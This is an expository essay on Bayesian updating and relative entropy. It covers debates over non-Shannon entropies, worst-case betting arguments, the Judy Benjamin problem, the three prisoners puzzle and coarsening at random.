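Caticha and Giffin accept the weaker axiom and prove that it leaves exactly this family when the two systems are identical. They argue that η must belong to the system, not to the person reasoning, because people with the same prior and the same information should reach the same conclusion.

Suppose one system on Earth has η₁ and another in a distant galaxy has η₂. They are independent, so inferring them jointly, with a single η, must give the same result as inferring them separately. This happens only if both separate inferences also use that η, so η₁ = η₂. Any system on Earth is independent of something far away, so all systems must share one value. Caticha and Giffin determine this value from experience. Statistical mechanics, which Jaynes derived by maximising ordinary entropy, works for everything in or near thermal equilibrium, so η = 0.

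The argument assumes that one measure applies to everything, including any pair of systems taken together. Someone who thinks that different systems call for different measures can treat the Earth and the galaxy separately and decline to combine them in one minimisation. The final step also relies on empirical evidence. That evidence is good support for η = 0 in equilibrium physics, but the physicists who favour other entropies mostly want them for systems far from equilibrium or with strong correlations. Nobody has shown that a measure that works for gases is also the right one for revising opinions about whether it will rain.

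In *Towards an Informational Pragmatic Realism* (2014), Caticha returned to the stronger requirement that independent priors update to a product when we receive independent information about each system. His reason, quoted in *The Inference Framework* (2022), is that independence is a feature of the prior, and we shouldn't update a feature "unless the evidence requires it". *The Inferential Design of Entropy and its Application to Quantum Measurements* (2018) argues that such criteria are easier to agree on because they specify when not to update, and there is only one way to leave a belief unchanged.

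This is probably the best defence of the strong axiom, but it has to be about cases where we receive information about both systems. The 2018 paper states its principle for cases where we receive information about only one of two independent systems, and requires our beliefs about the other to stay the same. Every f-divergence meets that requirement. If the constraint concerns only the first system, each state of that system corresponds to a block of joint states, and the proportions inside each block, which describe the second system, don't change.

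### The dispute over non-Shannon entropies

Physicists continued to disagree. Pressé and colleagues (2013), in *Nonadditive Entropies Yield Probability Distributions with Biases not Warranted by the Data*, argued that entropies such as Tsallis's introduce connections between events that no data support. Constantino Tsallis replied in 2015 that Shore and Johnson's axioms do not suit strongly correlated systems, and Pressé's group defended its position the same year. Jizba and Korbel, in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference* (2018), then argued that the axioms admit the one-parameter family, and gave two physical examples, a pair of quantum bits and the momentum of particles from proton collisions. Oikonomou and Bagci (2019), in *Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data and incorrect updating*, answered that Rényi entropy violates both system independence and subset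 independence. Jizba and Korbel published a comment disputing this.

Recent papers have mostly agreed with Uffink about the logic. *q-Exponential Random Graphs* (2026) traces Shore and Johnson's error to a hidden assumption that the joint distribution factorises. Korbel (2026), in *Foundations of entropy in complex systems*, concludes that assuming factorisation adds the information that the parts are uncorrelated, so we shouldn't assume it when we know facts only about each part. Ferro, Pos and Somazzi (2025), in *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, accordingly recommend ordinary entropy only where the strong form of independence holds.

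Korbel and Ferro's group describe the weaker axiom as a condition on the separate distributions: if we infer a joint distribution, the probabilities it gives for each system should match what we would have inferred for that system alone. The Rényi family fails this condition unless we also restrict the search to product distributions. Take the object that weighs 1, 2 or 3 kg with an expected weight of 2.5 kg, and add an unrelated coin that lands heads with probability 0.8. If we use the Rényi entropy of order 1/2, which corresponds to squared Hellinger distance, including the coin changes the inferred probability that the object weighs 1 kg from 0.1283 to 0.1296. With reversed relative entropy the change is larger, from 0.137 to 0.140.

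Anyone who uses these entropies for inference faces a dilemma. If they impose independence by hand, the joint distribution is a product and the entropies lose their supposed ability to reveal correlations. If they don't, a constraint on one system affects conclusions about another, by an amount that depends on η. Oikonomou and Bagci are right about system independence if it is meant to apply when we don't already know that the systems are independent, but Jizba and Korbel's family remains admissible if it is meant to apply when we do.

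Defenders of other entropies can answer that news about one part of a strongly correlated system should affect our opinion of another part. Ferro and colleagues argue that ordinary entropy can't allow for this. If the parts of a system always have independent distributions, the effective number of states of the whole is the product of the numbers for the parts, so it grows exponentially with the system's size. In many complex systems, the effective number of states grows faster or more slowly than that.

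This argument applies only to maximum entropy with a uniform prior. Relative entropy minimisation preserves independence only if the prior contains it. In the example of rain in two towns, where the prior linked their weather, forecasts of 0.8 for each town gave a probability of 0.725 for rain in both, well above the 0.64 that independence would give. Someone who knows that a system is strongly correlated can put the correlations in the prior, where others can see them. The parameter η adds a correlation with no reason given for its size.

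We could instead learn η from data, like any other parameter of a statistical model. *Learn your entropy from informative data* (2025) proposes the axiom that we should not be able to infer the value of such a parameter from a completely uniform distribution. Within the family, only Rényi entropy satisfies this axiom. Since Rényi and Tsallis entropies of the same order select the same distribution, the axiom affects only how we estimate η, not the distribution we infer for a given η. Choosing a family of distributions this way may be sensible for a scientist with plenty of data, but it doesn't tell us what to believe before such data exist.

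*Reformulation Invariance* tries to settle the argument by adding an axiom about weights. Its example is a building in which each room has a rent for each occupant. Knowing the total rent for a floor gives us no direct information about how that rent is divided between the rooms, so the paper requires us to process the two kinds of information independently, whatever the weights are. It proves that relative entropy is the only member of the power family that satisfies the formal version of this axiom.

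The axiom is less intuitively convincing than invariance under refinement. We can't take it to mean that the inferred ratios must stay the same when the total changes, because under relative entropy minimisation they usually don't. Each face of Jaynes's die is 1.449 times as probable as the one before when the expected score is 4.5, and about 1.88 times as probable when it is 5. The formal axiom allows for this by letting the prior differ from one set of weights to another. Someone who doubted that relative entropy was the right choice would therefore probably doubt this axiom too.

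### The worst-case argument

Another justification, which does not use independence, is based on how badly we could do if we adopted one distribution and the true one were another that the constraint allows. Flemming Topsøe published the central idea in 1979, and Grünwald gives a version with a prior in *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through* (2000).

Suppose a bookmaker sells tickets on each state. A ticket on x costs 1 and pays 1/q(x) if x occurs, so the bets are fair according to the prior q. In each round, a bettor divides all their capital among the states in the proportions p(x). When x occurs, their capital is multiplied by p(x)/q(x). Over many rounds, its growth depends on the average of ln(p(x)/q(x)) under the true distribution. The *logarithmic loss relative to the prior* is the negative of this logarithm. If the bettor knew the true distribution, they would do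 best to set p equal to it. They know only that it satisfies a linear constraint, so they might choose the p with the smallest worst-case expected loss.

Relative entropy minimisation selects the distribution p* with the smallest worst-case expected loss for a bettor who chooses p and loses −ln(p(x)/q(x)) when x occurs. Suppose p* has the exponential form, so that ln(p*(x)/q(x)) = λ f(x) − ln Z. The average of this quantity depends only on the expected value of f, which is the same for every permitted distribution. A bettor who chooses p* therefore has expected loss −D(p*‖q) whichever permitted distribution is true. Any other choice p has a larger expected loss, −D(p*‖q) + D(p*‖p), if the true distribution is p*, so its worst case is worse.

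For Jaynes's die, the expected score is 4.5 and each winning ticket pays 6. A bettor who uses the rule's answer has an average logarithmic growth of 0.178 a round, which typically multiplies their capital by about 1.195. A second bettor uses probabilities that rise in equal steps from 0.024 to 0.310, which also give an expected score of 4.5. If the die in fact lands on one with probability 0.3 and on six with probability 0.7, the second bettor's capital typically shrinks by about 14% a round. A third bettor, who puts half on four and half on five, loses everything at the first six.

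Grünwald concludes from this that p* may be a good strategy for a particular game even if it is quite different from the true distribution, so we don't have to regard it as our best guess at that distribution. We also know in advance how well the strategy will do on average.

### What the worst-case argument assumes

The argument assumes that the true distribution satisfies the constraint. It also takes as given the states and the prior, which determine what tickets exist and what they pay. Finally, it assumes that one should guard against the worst case. A person whose prior expresses real opinions may think that some permitted distributions are far more plausible than others, and see no reason to guard against all of them equally.

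The choice of loss matters just as much. Suppose we score a forecast for the die by adding up the squared differences between its probabilities and the result, counting the face that comes up as 1 and the others as 0. The forecast with equal steps has an expected loss of 0.776 whichever permitted distribution is true, while the rule's answer could have an expected loss as high as 0.823, so the equal steps do better in the worst case. To justify relative entropy by the worst-case argument, we therefore have to explain why we should care about logarithmic loss.

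There are some good reasons to use logarithmic loss. It measures the growth of reinvested money, and it depends only on the probability we gave to what actually happened. Landes and Williamson (2013), in *Objective Bayesianism and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, use worst-case loss to justify three norms at once: that degrees of belief should be probabilities, that they should fit the evidence about physical probabilities, and that they should otherwise be as even as possible between the basic propositions. They show that minimising worst-case expected loss amounts to maximising a generalised entropy, but their case for the standard entropy rests partly on invariance under changes of language.

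The theorem also fails for some constraints. Grünwald says adjusted versions hold for inequalities, but not when the permitted distributions do not form a convex set. He gives the example of two states, a uniform prior, and the information that the first state has probability either 0.1 or 0.95. Relative entropy minimisation selects 0.1, because it is closer to 0.5. If the true probability is 0.95, the expected logarithmic loss is then 2.19. Keeping 0.5 gives an expected loss of 0.69 in either case, and Grünwald thinks this is more reasonable.

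The worst-case answer is less attractive when we learn that two matters are independent, as in the example of the neighbouring towns with strongly linked weather. Any distribution can be written as a mixture of independent distributions, because a distribution that is certain of one state counts as independent. The cautious bettor therefore sticks with the prior, in which the towns' weather nearly always matches, and in effect ignores the news. Relative entropy minimisation at least selects distributions in which the towns' weather is independent.

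### Looking through the same glasses

Grünwald also uses the game to limit dependence on the description. If a prior is available, the invariance theorem applies, and he interprets it to mean that a finer description only divides the same betting tickets into smaller ones. Without a prior, there is no reason to think that the uniform prior on whatever states we happened to list gives the right odds.

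He proposes to start from what we have observed. If the constraint fixes the expected value of a quantity f, we should put the uniform distribution on the possible values of f instead of on the states. For the die, f is the score, so each value from one to six gets 1/6. If we list two orientations for the six, making seven states, the six still gets a prior probability of 1/6 in total. With an expected score of 4.5, its probability is then 0.347 in both descriptions, whereas a uniform prior on the seven states gave 0.420.

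This leaves open how to divide the probability of a six between its two orientations. Grünwald therefore considers every prior that fits the uniform distribution on the values of f, and accepts only answers that are the same for all of them. He proves that the answers are independent of the description exactly when, among the states the constraint allows, f determines the quantity we ask about. For other questions, he recommends against using maximum entropy.

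He also identifies cases that require no guessing. If a quantity is a constant plus a multiple of f, the constraint determines its expected value. For instance, if the expected score is 4.5, the expected value of twice the score is 9. Logarithmic loss also has this form, which is why the bettor can predict its expected value correctly while being wrong about the die.

Grünwald's method resembles Jaeger's, which applied maximum entropy to the coarsest groups of states that a constraint distinguishes. Both have the weakness that a statement excluding almost nothing can still change the answer, because it adds a distinction to our observations.

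This may be acceptable when an instrument measures f, as with a score or a weight, because the instrument then supplies a natural list of values. But when f comes from how somebody phrased a statement, the phrasing affects the answer much as the choice of states did.

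## What happens when the constraint is a conditional probability?

Minimising different f-divergences gives different results when the constraint fixes a conditional probability, such as the chance of a flood if it rains. Information often comes in this form, so Van Fraassen used such a constraint in 1981 to test relative entropy minimisation. The result troubled him, and philosophers still argue about it.

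### The radio message

The example continues a scene from the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy Benjamin's Blue Army patrol gets lost during war games. The ground is divided into Blue and Red territory, each with a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area. Judy considers the four areas equally probable, so Blue has probability 0.5. She radios her headquarters. The duty officer doesn't know whether she has strayed into Red territory but, before the radio fails, tells her that if she has, the probability that she is in its Headquarters Company area is 3/4.

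Let r be Judy's new probability for Red. The message divides r into 0.75r for the Red headquarters area and 0.25r for the Red second area, but it doesn't fix r. If we split relative entropy by groups, with Blue and Red as the groups, the total is

r ln( r / 0.5 ) + (1 − r) ln( (1 − r) / 0.5 ) + r d.

Here d is the relative entropy inside Red, where the split changes from 1/2 and 1/2 to 3/4 and 1/4, so d = 0.75 ln 1.5 + 0.25 ln 0.5 = 0.131. The split inside Blue does not change, so Blue adds no such term.

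The sum of the first two terms is smallest when r stays at 0.5, and it barely changes near that value. The third term is proportional to r, so moving a little probability from Red to Blue lowers the total. At the minimum, ln( r / (1 − r) ) + d = 0, so the ratio of Red to Blue is exp(−0.131), or 0.877, and r is 0.467.

So the probability of Blue rises to 0.533, with 0.351 on the Red headquarters area and 0.117 on the Red second area. The relative entropy to the prior is 0.0633, compared with 0.0654 if Blue had stayed at 0.5.

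Van Fraassen treats Blue as a single area, because the message doesn't distinguish between its two halves. With two Blue areas, the probability of each would rise from 0.25 to 0.266 and the total would be the same, as the invariance theorem guarantees. With a new uniform prior on the three areas, Blue's probability would rise from 1/3 to 0.363, but that result differs because the prior has changed. Blue's probability rises in every version, so this difficulty is separate from dependence on the description.

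### Why the rise looks wrong

The officer told Judy how to divide the probability of Red between its two areas and said he didn't know whether she was in Red. Most people think the probability of Blue should stay at 0.5, with 0.375 on the Red headquarters area and 0.125 on the Red second area. Grove and Halpern (2013), in *Probability Update*, first presented in 1997, report that audiences overwhelmingly gave this answer when Van Fraassen surveyed them informally.

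It is also strange that the probability of Blue rises whatever odds the officer states, unless they are even. Odds of 1 to 3 raise it to 0.533, just as odds of 3 to 1 do. Van Fraassen joked that the danger of being in the enemy's headquarters area was leading Judy into "wishful thinking". Grove and Halpern ask what she should do if she knows beforehand that she will hear uneven odds. She then already knows that she will raise her probability for Blue, so it seems that she should raise it before the message comes.

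This violates a principle called *reflection*, which requires a person's present probability to equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have later. Violating it can cost money. Suppose Judy knows that the officer will say either 3 to 1 or 1 to 3. Before the message, she considers 0.50 a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if she is in Red. After either message, she considers 0.467 fair. A bookmaker who sells her the ticket before the message and buys it back afterwards gains 0.033.

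But keeping Blue at 0.5 whatever the odds has a problem too. The rule's probability for Blue rises with the stated odds, from 0.578 at 7 to 1 to 0.654 at 99 to 1, and tends to 2/3. In the limit, the officer tells Judy that she is not in the Red second area. She can condition on that event, which leaves three equally probable areas, two of them Blue, so conditioning also gives Blue 2/3. P. M. Williams pointed this out to Van Fraassen, who added a footnote suggesting that it might be the beginning of the justification the rule needed.

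If an answer agrees with conditioning in the limit and changes smoothly with the odds, the probability of Blue has to rise at some point. To keep it at 0.5, we have to accept a sudden jump to 2/3 or deny that the extreme message amounts to excluding an area.

### Other measures of closeness

Van Fraassen, Hughes and Harman (1986), in *A problem for relative information minimizers, continued*, accepted the argument from the limiting case and gave up the intuition. They then found a second problem. Two other measures of closeness also agree with Jeffrey's rule, and each gives Judy a different probability for Blue. Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019), in *Learning From Conditionals*, extended the point to f-divergences in general. Their formulas give these values for Blue:

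| Measure | Odds 3 to 1 | Odds 7 to 1 | Odds 99 to 1 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 0.556 | 0.610 | 0.662 | 0.667 |
| Relative entropy | 0.533 | 0.578 | 0.654 | 0.667 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.517 | 0.546 | 0.625 | 0.667 |
| Reversed relative entropy | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The first three measures all raise the probability of Blue, but at different rates. The arguments from independence and from updating in stages give some reason to prefer relative entropy to the other two, but they don't rebut the view that the probability of Blue shouldn't rise at all.

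Only reversed relative entropy keeps Blue at 0.5, and it does so for all finite odds. When the message excludes the Red second area, every permitted distribution is infinitely far from the prior by this measure, so minimising it cannot select one. Eva and colleagues condition in that case, which gives 2/3. Their answer therefore stays at 0.5 even for odds of a million to one, but jumps to 2/3 for certainty.

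### Conditioning on the officer's opinion

Grove and Halpern read the message as a report of the officer's own probabilities. They think the mistake is to read it as an instruction to Judy about what to believe. On their reading, the message is an event outside Judy's original state space, and she can condition on it in a larger space that includes the officer's possible opinions.

Each opinion the officer might hold is a distribution over the four areas. Before the message, Judy spreads her probability uniformly over all such distributions. She trusts the officer, so her own probability for any event is the average of the probabilities he might have for it. This gives each area 1/4, as in the story. She also assumes that the officer would report his odds within Red, whatever they were, and nothing else.

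Under these assumptions, the officer's probability for Blue is independent of how he divides Red. Judy learns nothing about his probability for Blue from the division, so hers stays at 1/2 for any odds.

The result holds even for the extreme message, "certainly the headquarters area, if Red". Grove and Halpern assume that the officer rounds his figures, so this message means that the Red second area has at most a tiny share ε of Red's probability. The mathematician McCutcheon, in *Regression to the Mean and Judy Benjamin*, compares this with the message that the Red second area itself has probability at most ε. As ε shrinks, the probability of Blue tends to 1/2 if the message limits the share, and to 2/3 if it limits the probability itself. The opinions that fit a limit on the share form a wedge that narrows to nothing where the officer is certain of Blue, while those that fit a limit on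 the probability form a strip of constant width. The same ambiguity arises when we condition on two normal quantities being equal.

So Grove and Halpern can deny that the extreme message amounts to excluding an area, but only if the officer's probability for Blue is independent of how he divides Red. Every Dirichlet distribution over his opinions has this property, so the distribution needn't be uniform, but nothing in the story guarantees the independence. McCutcheon also finds the uniform distribution unrealistic. It makes the officer's probability for Blue over 390 times as likely to lie between 0.267 and 0.268 as below 0.001, yet an officer who has heard Judy describe her surroundings might well be nearly certain that she is in Red.

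### Keeping the probability of Red fixed

Douven and Romeijn (2009), in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, start from the intuition and require that Judy adopt the stated odds, keep Red at 0.5, and preserve the old proportions among her probabilities within each of Blue, the Red headquarters area and the Red second area. These three regions form a partition, and the requirements give them probabilities of 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125 respectively. Jeffrey's rule then determines her other probabilities.

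Richard Bradley had already proposed a rule for such cases, *Adams conditioning*, which changes the probabilities given some event A but leaves the probability of A unchanged. Minimising reversed relative entropy gives the same result. So does minimising relative entropy in the original direction, if we impose "Red has probability 0.5" as a second constraint. A defender of relative entropy minimisation can therefore accept the intuitive answer by treating the officer's "I don't know" as part of the information.

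Douven and Romeijn reply to the limiting case by considering what people learn from "if" sentences. Excluding the Red second area amounts to accepting "either you are not in Red, or you are in the headquarters area", which logicians call a *material conditional*. Conditioning on a material conditional always lowers the probability of its "if" part, provided the "if" part was uncertain and didn't already guarantee the "then" part.

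In their counterexample, Sarah and her sister Marian plan to have drinks at a hotel, indoors if it rains. Marian learns that a wedding party will occupy the indoor area if it rains, and tells Sarah that if it rains, they can't have their drinks. This shouldn't make Sarah more optimistic about the weather. But suppose her probability for rain was 0.3 and her probability for an indoor booking was 0.1, independently of the weather, so that rain with drinks had probability 0.27. Conditioning on the material conditional rules out rain with drinks and lowers her probability for rain to 0.03/0.73, or about 0.04.

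Eva and colleagues answer that Sarah has learned not only the conditional but also that something will keep them from drinking indoors if it rains. When she conditions on the booking, which is independent of the weather, the probability of rain stays at 0.3 and the probability that it rains and they have drinks falls to 0. Their diagnosis doesn't rescue Williams's argument, however. It shows that someone who hears "if A, then B" may need to condition on the fact that made the speaker say it, and this fact may have no bearing on A.

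McCutcheon's test counts against always keeping the probability of the "if" part fixed. Suppose the officer has excluded the Red second area but neither Blue nor the Red headquarters area. He could tell Judy that if she is in Red, she is certainly not in the second area. Keeping the probability of Red fixed leaves Blue at 1/2. Or he could tell her that if she is not in the Red headquarters area, she is certainly not in the Red second area. Keeping the probability of that "if" part fixed leaves the headquarters area at 1/4 and raises Blue to 3/4. An officer who had settled on either form in advance would send it in exactly the same circumstances, so Judy shouldn't reach different answers. Conditioning gives Blue 2/3 in both cases.

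Douven and Romeijn don't apply their solution to every conditional. In another of their examples, someone has shot and robbed a jeweller. Kate thinks that Henry may be the robber but strongly doubts that he would shoot anyone. An inspector tells her that if Henry robbed the jeweller, he also shot him. Kate should now lower her probability for the "if" part, that Henry was the robber.

To cover both kinds of case, Douven and Romeijn minimise a Hellinger distance with a weight on each state, which measures how reluctant the person is to change that state's probability. In their numerical example, the "if" part starts with probability 0.8, and the person learns that the odds for the "then" part, given the "if" part, are 3 to 1. Raising the weights on the two states in which the "then" part is true from 1 to 5 to 100 changes the new probability of the "if" part from 0.71 to 0.28 to 0.13. The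 weights largely determine the answer, and they admit that choosing them may be an art. The method can therefore match intuitions we already have about a case, but it gives little help when we have none.

### An argument from accuracy

Eva and colleagues look for a reason to prefer reversed relative entropy that doesn't depend on intuitions about Judy. They measure inaccuracy with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a distribution p by −ln p(x) when x is the true state. Judy can use her prior q to calculate each permitted distribution's expected penalty, −Σ q(x) ln p(x). This exceeds the prior's expected penalty by Σ q(x) ln( q(x)/p(x) ), which is the reversed relative entropy. So if she chooses the permitted distribution with the lowest expected inaccuracy under her prior, she minimises reversed relative entropy.

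Eva and colleagues consider all *strictly proper* scores, meaning those for which any distribution has a better expected score than every other when the expectation is calculated with that distribution. Each such score leads to a Bregman divergence, and relative entropy is the only Bregman divergence that is also an f-divergence. Anyone who wants to maximise expected accuracy and always agree with Jeffrey's rule must therefore use the logarithmic score, with the prior as the first argument of the relative entropy.

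The weak point is that Judy calculates the expectation from a prior she has just learned is wrong about Red. The worst-case argument for relative entropy minimisation uses the same score but takes expectations under the distributions the constraint permits, and it gives 0.533. So using the logarithmic score isn't enough to decide between the two answers.

Minimising reversed relative entropy also never changes the probability of the "if" part when the constraint is only a conditional probability, and Eva and colleagues agree that this probability sometimes should change. In their example, a scientist, Lena, expects an experiment to have a certain result, although all her hypotheses make that result improbable. An assistant then tells her that an earlier calculation was wrong and that one hypothesis makes the result probable. Her confidence in that hypothesis should rise, but it should fall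 if she had expected the result not to occur.

They therefore add a constraint before minimising. The "if" part must become more probable if the "then" part had a prior probability above 1/2, stay the same if that prior was exactly 1/2, and become less probable if it was below 1/2. Judy gave the headquarters areas a total probability of exactly 1/2, so Red stays at 0.5.

After a small change to the story, the strategy as stated gives no answer. Suppose that Judy had given the two Blue areas 0.26 and 0.24, with the headquarters area slightly more probable. The headquarters areas then have 0.51 in total, so Red must rise above 0.5. Reversed relative entropy keeps falling as Red approaches 0.5 from above, and is smallest at exactly 0.5, which the constraint excludes. As with some other strict inequalities, no distribution that satisfies the constraint is the closest.

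Günther and Trpin (2022), in *Bayesians Still Don't Learn from Conditionals*, give a different kind of counterexample. In one, Bob expects his friend Laura to perform a rain dance tomorrow, because she often does. Someone tells him that if it is sunny, Laura will perform one. Since Bob already gave the dance a probability above 1/2, the strategy requires him to become more confident that it will be sunny. Günther and Trpin also argue that the unchanged probability of Red is a result we want from a solution, not part of what Judy heard.

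### Defences of the rule's answer

The worst-case argument helps explain why the probability of Blue rises. Suppose Judy bets against a bookmaker whose odds match her prior. The officer's information about Red helps her only if she is in Red. If she keeps 0.5 of her capital on Blue, her average logarithmic growth is 0.131 a round in Red and zero in Blue. With 0.533 on Blue, it is 0.063 in either case. The rule moves part of her stake to Blue to compensate for the information being no help there.

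This is a sensible strategy for someone who wants a guarantee. But if Judy thinks the message has no bearing on Blue, she expects average growth of 0.065 from keeping Blue at 0.5, which is slightly more than the rule guarantees. Her reason for accepting 0.533 would be caution, and she needn't believe that Blue has become more probable.

Counting gives another argument for a rise in the probability of Blue. We can divide the ground into many small plots of equal size and treat as equally probable every set of plots that contains three times as many from the Red headquarters area as from the Red second area. Nearly all these sets contain about half of the Blue plots but only about 41% of the Red plots, because few sets that include half of Red have the required imbalance. The expected share of Blue is then about 0.551, and it tends to 2/3 as the required ratio grows. So Blue also rises under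 a method that uses no measure of closeness, though not to the same number. This method assumes a uniform distribution over sets of plots, which the story supports no more than it supports Grove and Halpern's uniform distribution over opinions.

Vasudevan (2020), in *Entropy and Insufficient Reason*, argues that Judy's use of maximum entropy expresses "epistemic charity" towards the officer and is not an attempt to be as uncertain as possible. She assumes that his report leaves out nothing relevant. That assumption gives her good reason to treat the stated probability as the only constraint and not to add one of her own, such as that Red stays at 0.5. The assumption is less natural in Van Fraassen's story, where the radio fails straight after the message and the officer may have had more to say.

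In *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin*, McCutcheon (2019) re-examined the example behind this interpretation and constructed another that favours reversed relative entropy. He concluded that the rule's implicit assumptions differ from those Vasudevan identified.

### What the officer knew, and what he would have reported

The officer must have learned something that led him to odds of 3 to 1. Each of the three possibilities below gives exactly those odds within Red, and in each one Judy conditions on what the officer learned.

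| What the officer learned | New probability of Blue |
|---|---|
| Searchers who had a 2/3 chance of finding Judy in the Red second area, if she was there, found nobody | 0.600 |
| Red sentries send three out of four stray patrols to their headquarters area | 0.500 |
| A witness gave a report that is three times as probable if Judy is in the Red headquarters area as if she is anywhere else | 0.333 |

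In the first case, the failed search makes the Red second area less probable, and the probabilities of the other three areas rise in proportion. In the second, the officer learns something about what happens in Red, but nothing about whether Judy is there. In the third, the report favours one Red area over both Blue ones, so the probability of Blue falls.

The message does not include how probable the officer's evidence is in Blue. Suppose that the evidence is three times as probable in the Red headquarters area as in the Red second area, and b times as probable in Blue as in the Red second area. Blue then has probability b/(b + 2). The three cases in the table correspond to b = 3, 2 and 1. Relative entropy minimisation gives the same answer as b = 2.28, which is 3 to the power 0.75, because its exponential form multiplies the probabilities of the Red areas by 3 and 1 and that of Blue by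 a weighted geometric mean of the two, with weights 0.75 and 0.25. Reversed relative entropy corresponds to b = 2, the ordinary average of 3 and 1.

So each measure of closeness amounts to a guess about evidence Judy hasn't heard. If she knows only that b is between 1 and 3, her probability for Blue can be anything from 1/3 to 3/5. Eva and colleagues report that the philosopher Leendert Huisman recommends an indeterminate probability for Judy, which seems reasonable if she has no idea how the officer got his information.

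Judy also has to consider what else the officer could have told her. Suppose that if she were in Red, there would have been a 20% chance that he knew and said so. His admission of ignorance then raises the probability of Blue from 0.5 to 0.5/0.9, or 0.556, before she takes the odds into account. If he would have been equally likely to know and say that she was in Blue, the two effects cancel.

McCutcheon argues that the second kind of omission will often matter more. In his comparison, one of two equally skilled poker players has 98% of the chips, so the other has a 2% chance of winning. If you leave the room and come back to find both still playing, the player who had fewer chips now has a better than 2% chance, because that player was more likely to have been knocked out. Similarly, further evidence is more likely to exclude a small area than a large one. If the officer hasn't excluded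 Blue or either of the Red areas, this favours the smaller Red areas. He calls the effect regression to the mean.

McCutcheon tested it by simulating a four-player poker game. Each player represents one area and starts with 250 dollars, and a player's share of the money represents the officer's probability for that area as evidence accumulates. McCutcheon recorded the two Blue players' average combined share at moments when the Red money was split 3 to 1. It was about 0.527 in games of 75,000 hands, close to the rule's answer, and about 0.492 in games of 250,000 hands, which represent an officer who may have much more evidence. When one Red player had lost everything, the average was 0.664 in the shorter games and 0.653 in the longer ones, just below 2/3.

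The simulation assumes that evidence moves the officer's probabilities in small random steps, which may not be true of landmarks described over a radio. But its two results lie on opposite sides of 0.5 even though only the amount of evidence behind the message differs. McCutcheon concludes that the problem has no canonical solution, because the story doesn't specify how much the officer is likely to know. In *Fine-Grained Evidence*, Yablo (2026) makes a similar point about learning in general, that what a person should conclude from a message can depend on its "backstory", meaning how the information reached them.

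## Does the rule agree with conditioning on what was learned?

Judy's probability for Blue depended on what the officer knew and on what else he might have told her. This suggests a test for any method of updating. We enlarge the state space so that each state records both how things are and which message arrives, assign probabilities to these states, and condition on the message. Then we check whether the method gives the same answer when applied to the original states alone. Conditioning is a fair standard because the person is now certain that the message arrived, whatever it is about.

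Grünwald and Halpern call the original state space "naive" and the enlarged one "sophisticated"; here they are "small" and "large". They assume that nobody receives a message that an event has occurred when it hasn't. Even so, ordinary conditioning in the small space can disagree with conditioning in the large one.

### The three prisoners

Two of three prisoners, a, b and c, will die, and each has the same chance of being the survivor. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die. He argues that the answer can't affect his own chances, because at least one of the other two will certainly die. The jailer names b. The small space has three states, one for each possible survivor. The answer excludes the state in which b survives, and conditioning raises a's chance of survival from 1/3 to 1/2. But it would also have risen to 1/2 if the jailer had named c, so a could have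 reached the same conclusion without asking.

In the large space, each state pairs a survivor with an answer. The jailer has a choice only if a survives, and the story doesn't specify how he would choose. Let β be the probability that he names b if a survives. The answer "b" has probability β/3 + 1/3, and a's chance of survival given that answer is β/(1 + β).

| If a is the survivor, the jailer names b | a's chance of survival after "b" | a's chance of survival after "c" |
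|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 1/2 |
| Half the time | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Always | 1/2 | 0 |

Conditioning in the small space gives the right probability after the jailer says "b" only if he always names b when he has a choice, and in that case hearing "c" means that a will certainly die. No habit of the jailer's makes conditioning right for both answers. If he tosses a fair coin when he has a choice, a's chance of surviving stays at 1/3, as a originally argued.

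### Coarsening at random

By Bayes' theorem, a state's probability after a message is proportional to its prior probability times the chance of receiving that message in that state. Conditioning on an event U in the small space keeps the prior proportions among the states in U. It therefore agrees with Bayes' theorem exactly when the chance of receiving the message "U" is the same in every state of U that has positive prior probability. Statisticians call this condition *coarsening at random*, because the message is a coarse description of the true state. Prisoner a hears "b" with chance β if he is the survivor and with chance 1 if c is the survivor, so the condition fails unless β = 1.

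The condition comes from work on incomplete data. Grünwald and Halpern give the example of a trial that measures how a drug changes patients' blood pressure. Some patients drop out, and for them the only message is that the change had some value. Coarsening at random then means that patients are equally likely to drop out whatever the change was. If those who respond badly tend to leave, the remaining patients make the drug look better than it is. This can't be detected from the data alone. Gill, van der Laan and Robins proved in 1997 that, when there are finitely many possible messages, any frequencies of those messages are compatible with coarsening at random.

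The condition is guaranteed for every prior exactly when no two possible messages overlap, as when a colleague always reports either "red" or "not red". If there are just two possible messages and they overlap, the condition fails unless the overlap has probability 0 or 1. Suppose that some possible state fits only the first message. That state produces the first message with certainty, so the condition requires the same certainty in every state the message fits, including those in the overlap. No state in the overlap can then produce the second message, and by the same condition no other state can either, which contradicts the assumption that the second message is possible.

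The condition can hold when there are three overlapping messages. Suppose a visitor asks the jailer to name any one of the two condemned prisoners, and the jailer tosses a fair coin to choose. Each of the three possible answers then has a chance of 1/2 in both of the states it fits. If the visitor hears "b", conditioning in the small space is correct, and a's chance of survival is 1/2. So the same answer can justify different conclusions for the visitor and for prisoner a. Grünwald and Halpern show that, if each of the three might survive, only a fair coin satisfies the condition.

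Instead of tossing a coin, the jailer could pick a prisoner's file at random, announce the name if that prisoner is condemned, and otherwise put the file back and pick again. Grünwald and Halpern prove that every distribution satisfying coarsening at random can come from a procedure like this one. Someone chooses a test without regard to the true state and may discard the result and start again, provided that the chance of discarding (here 1/3) is the same in every state.

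### Messages that state probabilities

In Jeffrey conditioning, the message gives a new probability for each cell of a partition. A message is now accurate if these probabilities equal the cells' probabilities conditional on its arrival. Grünwald and Halpern prove that Jeffrey's formula agrees with conditioning in the large space exactly when, within each cell, the message is equally probable given every state, though its probability may differ from one cell to another.

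The person at the misted window raised the probability of a wet lawn from 0.5 to 0.7 and that of rain from 0.45 to 0.59. The change for rain relied on the glimpse being as probable after a rainy night as after a dry one, for a given condition of the lawn. Suppose instead that rain also mists the window, and that such a hazy glimpse is twice as probable after rain, whether the lawn is wet or dry. If the person again gives a wet lawn a probability of 0.7, the probability of rain should be 0.677.

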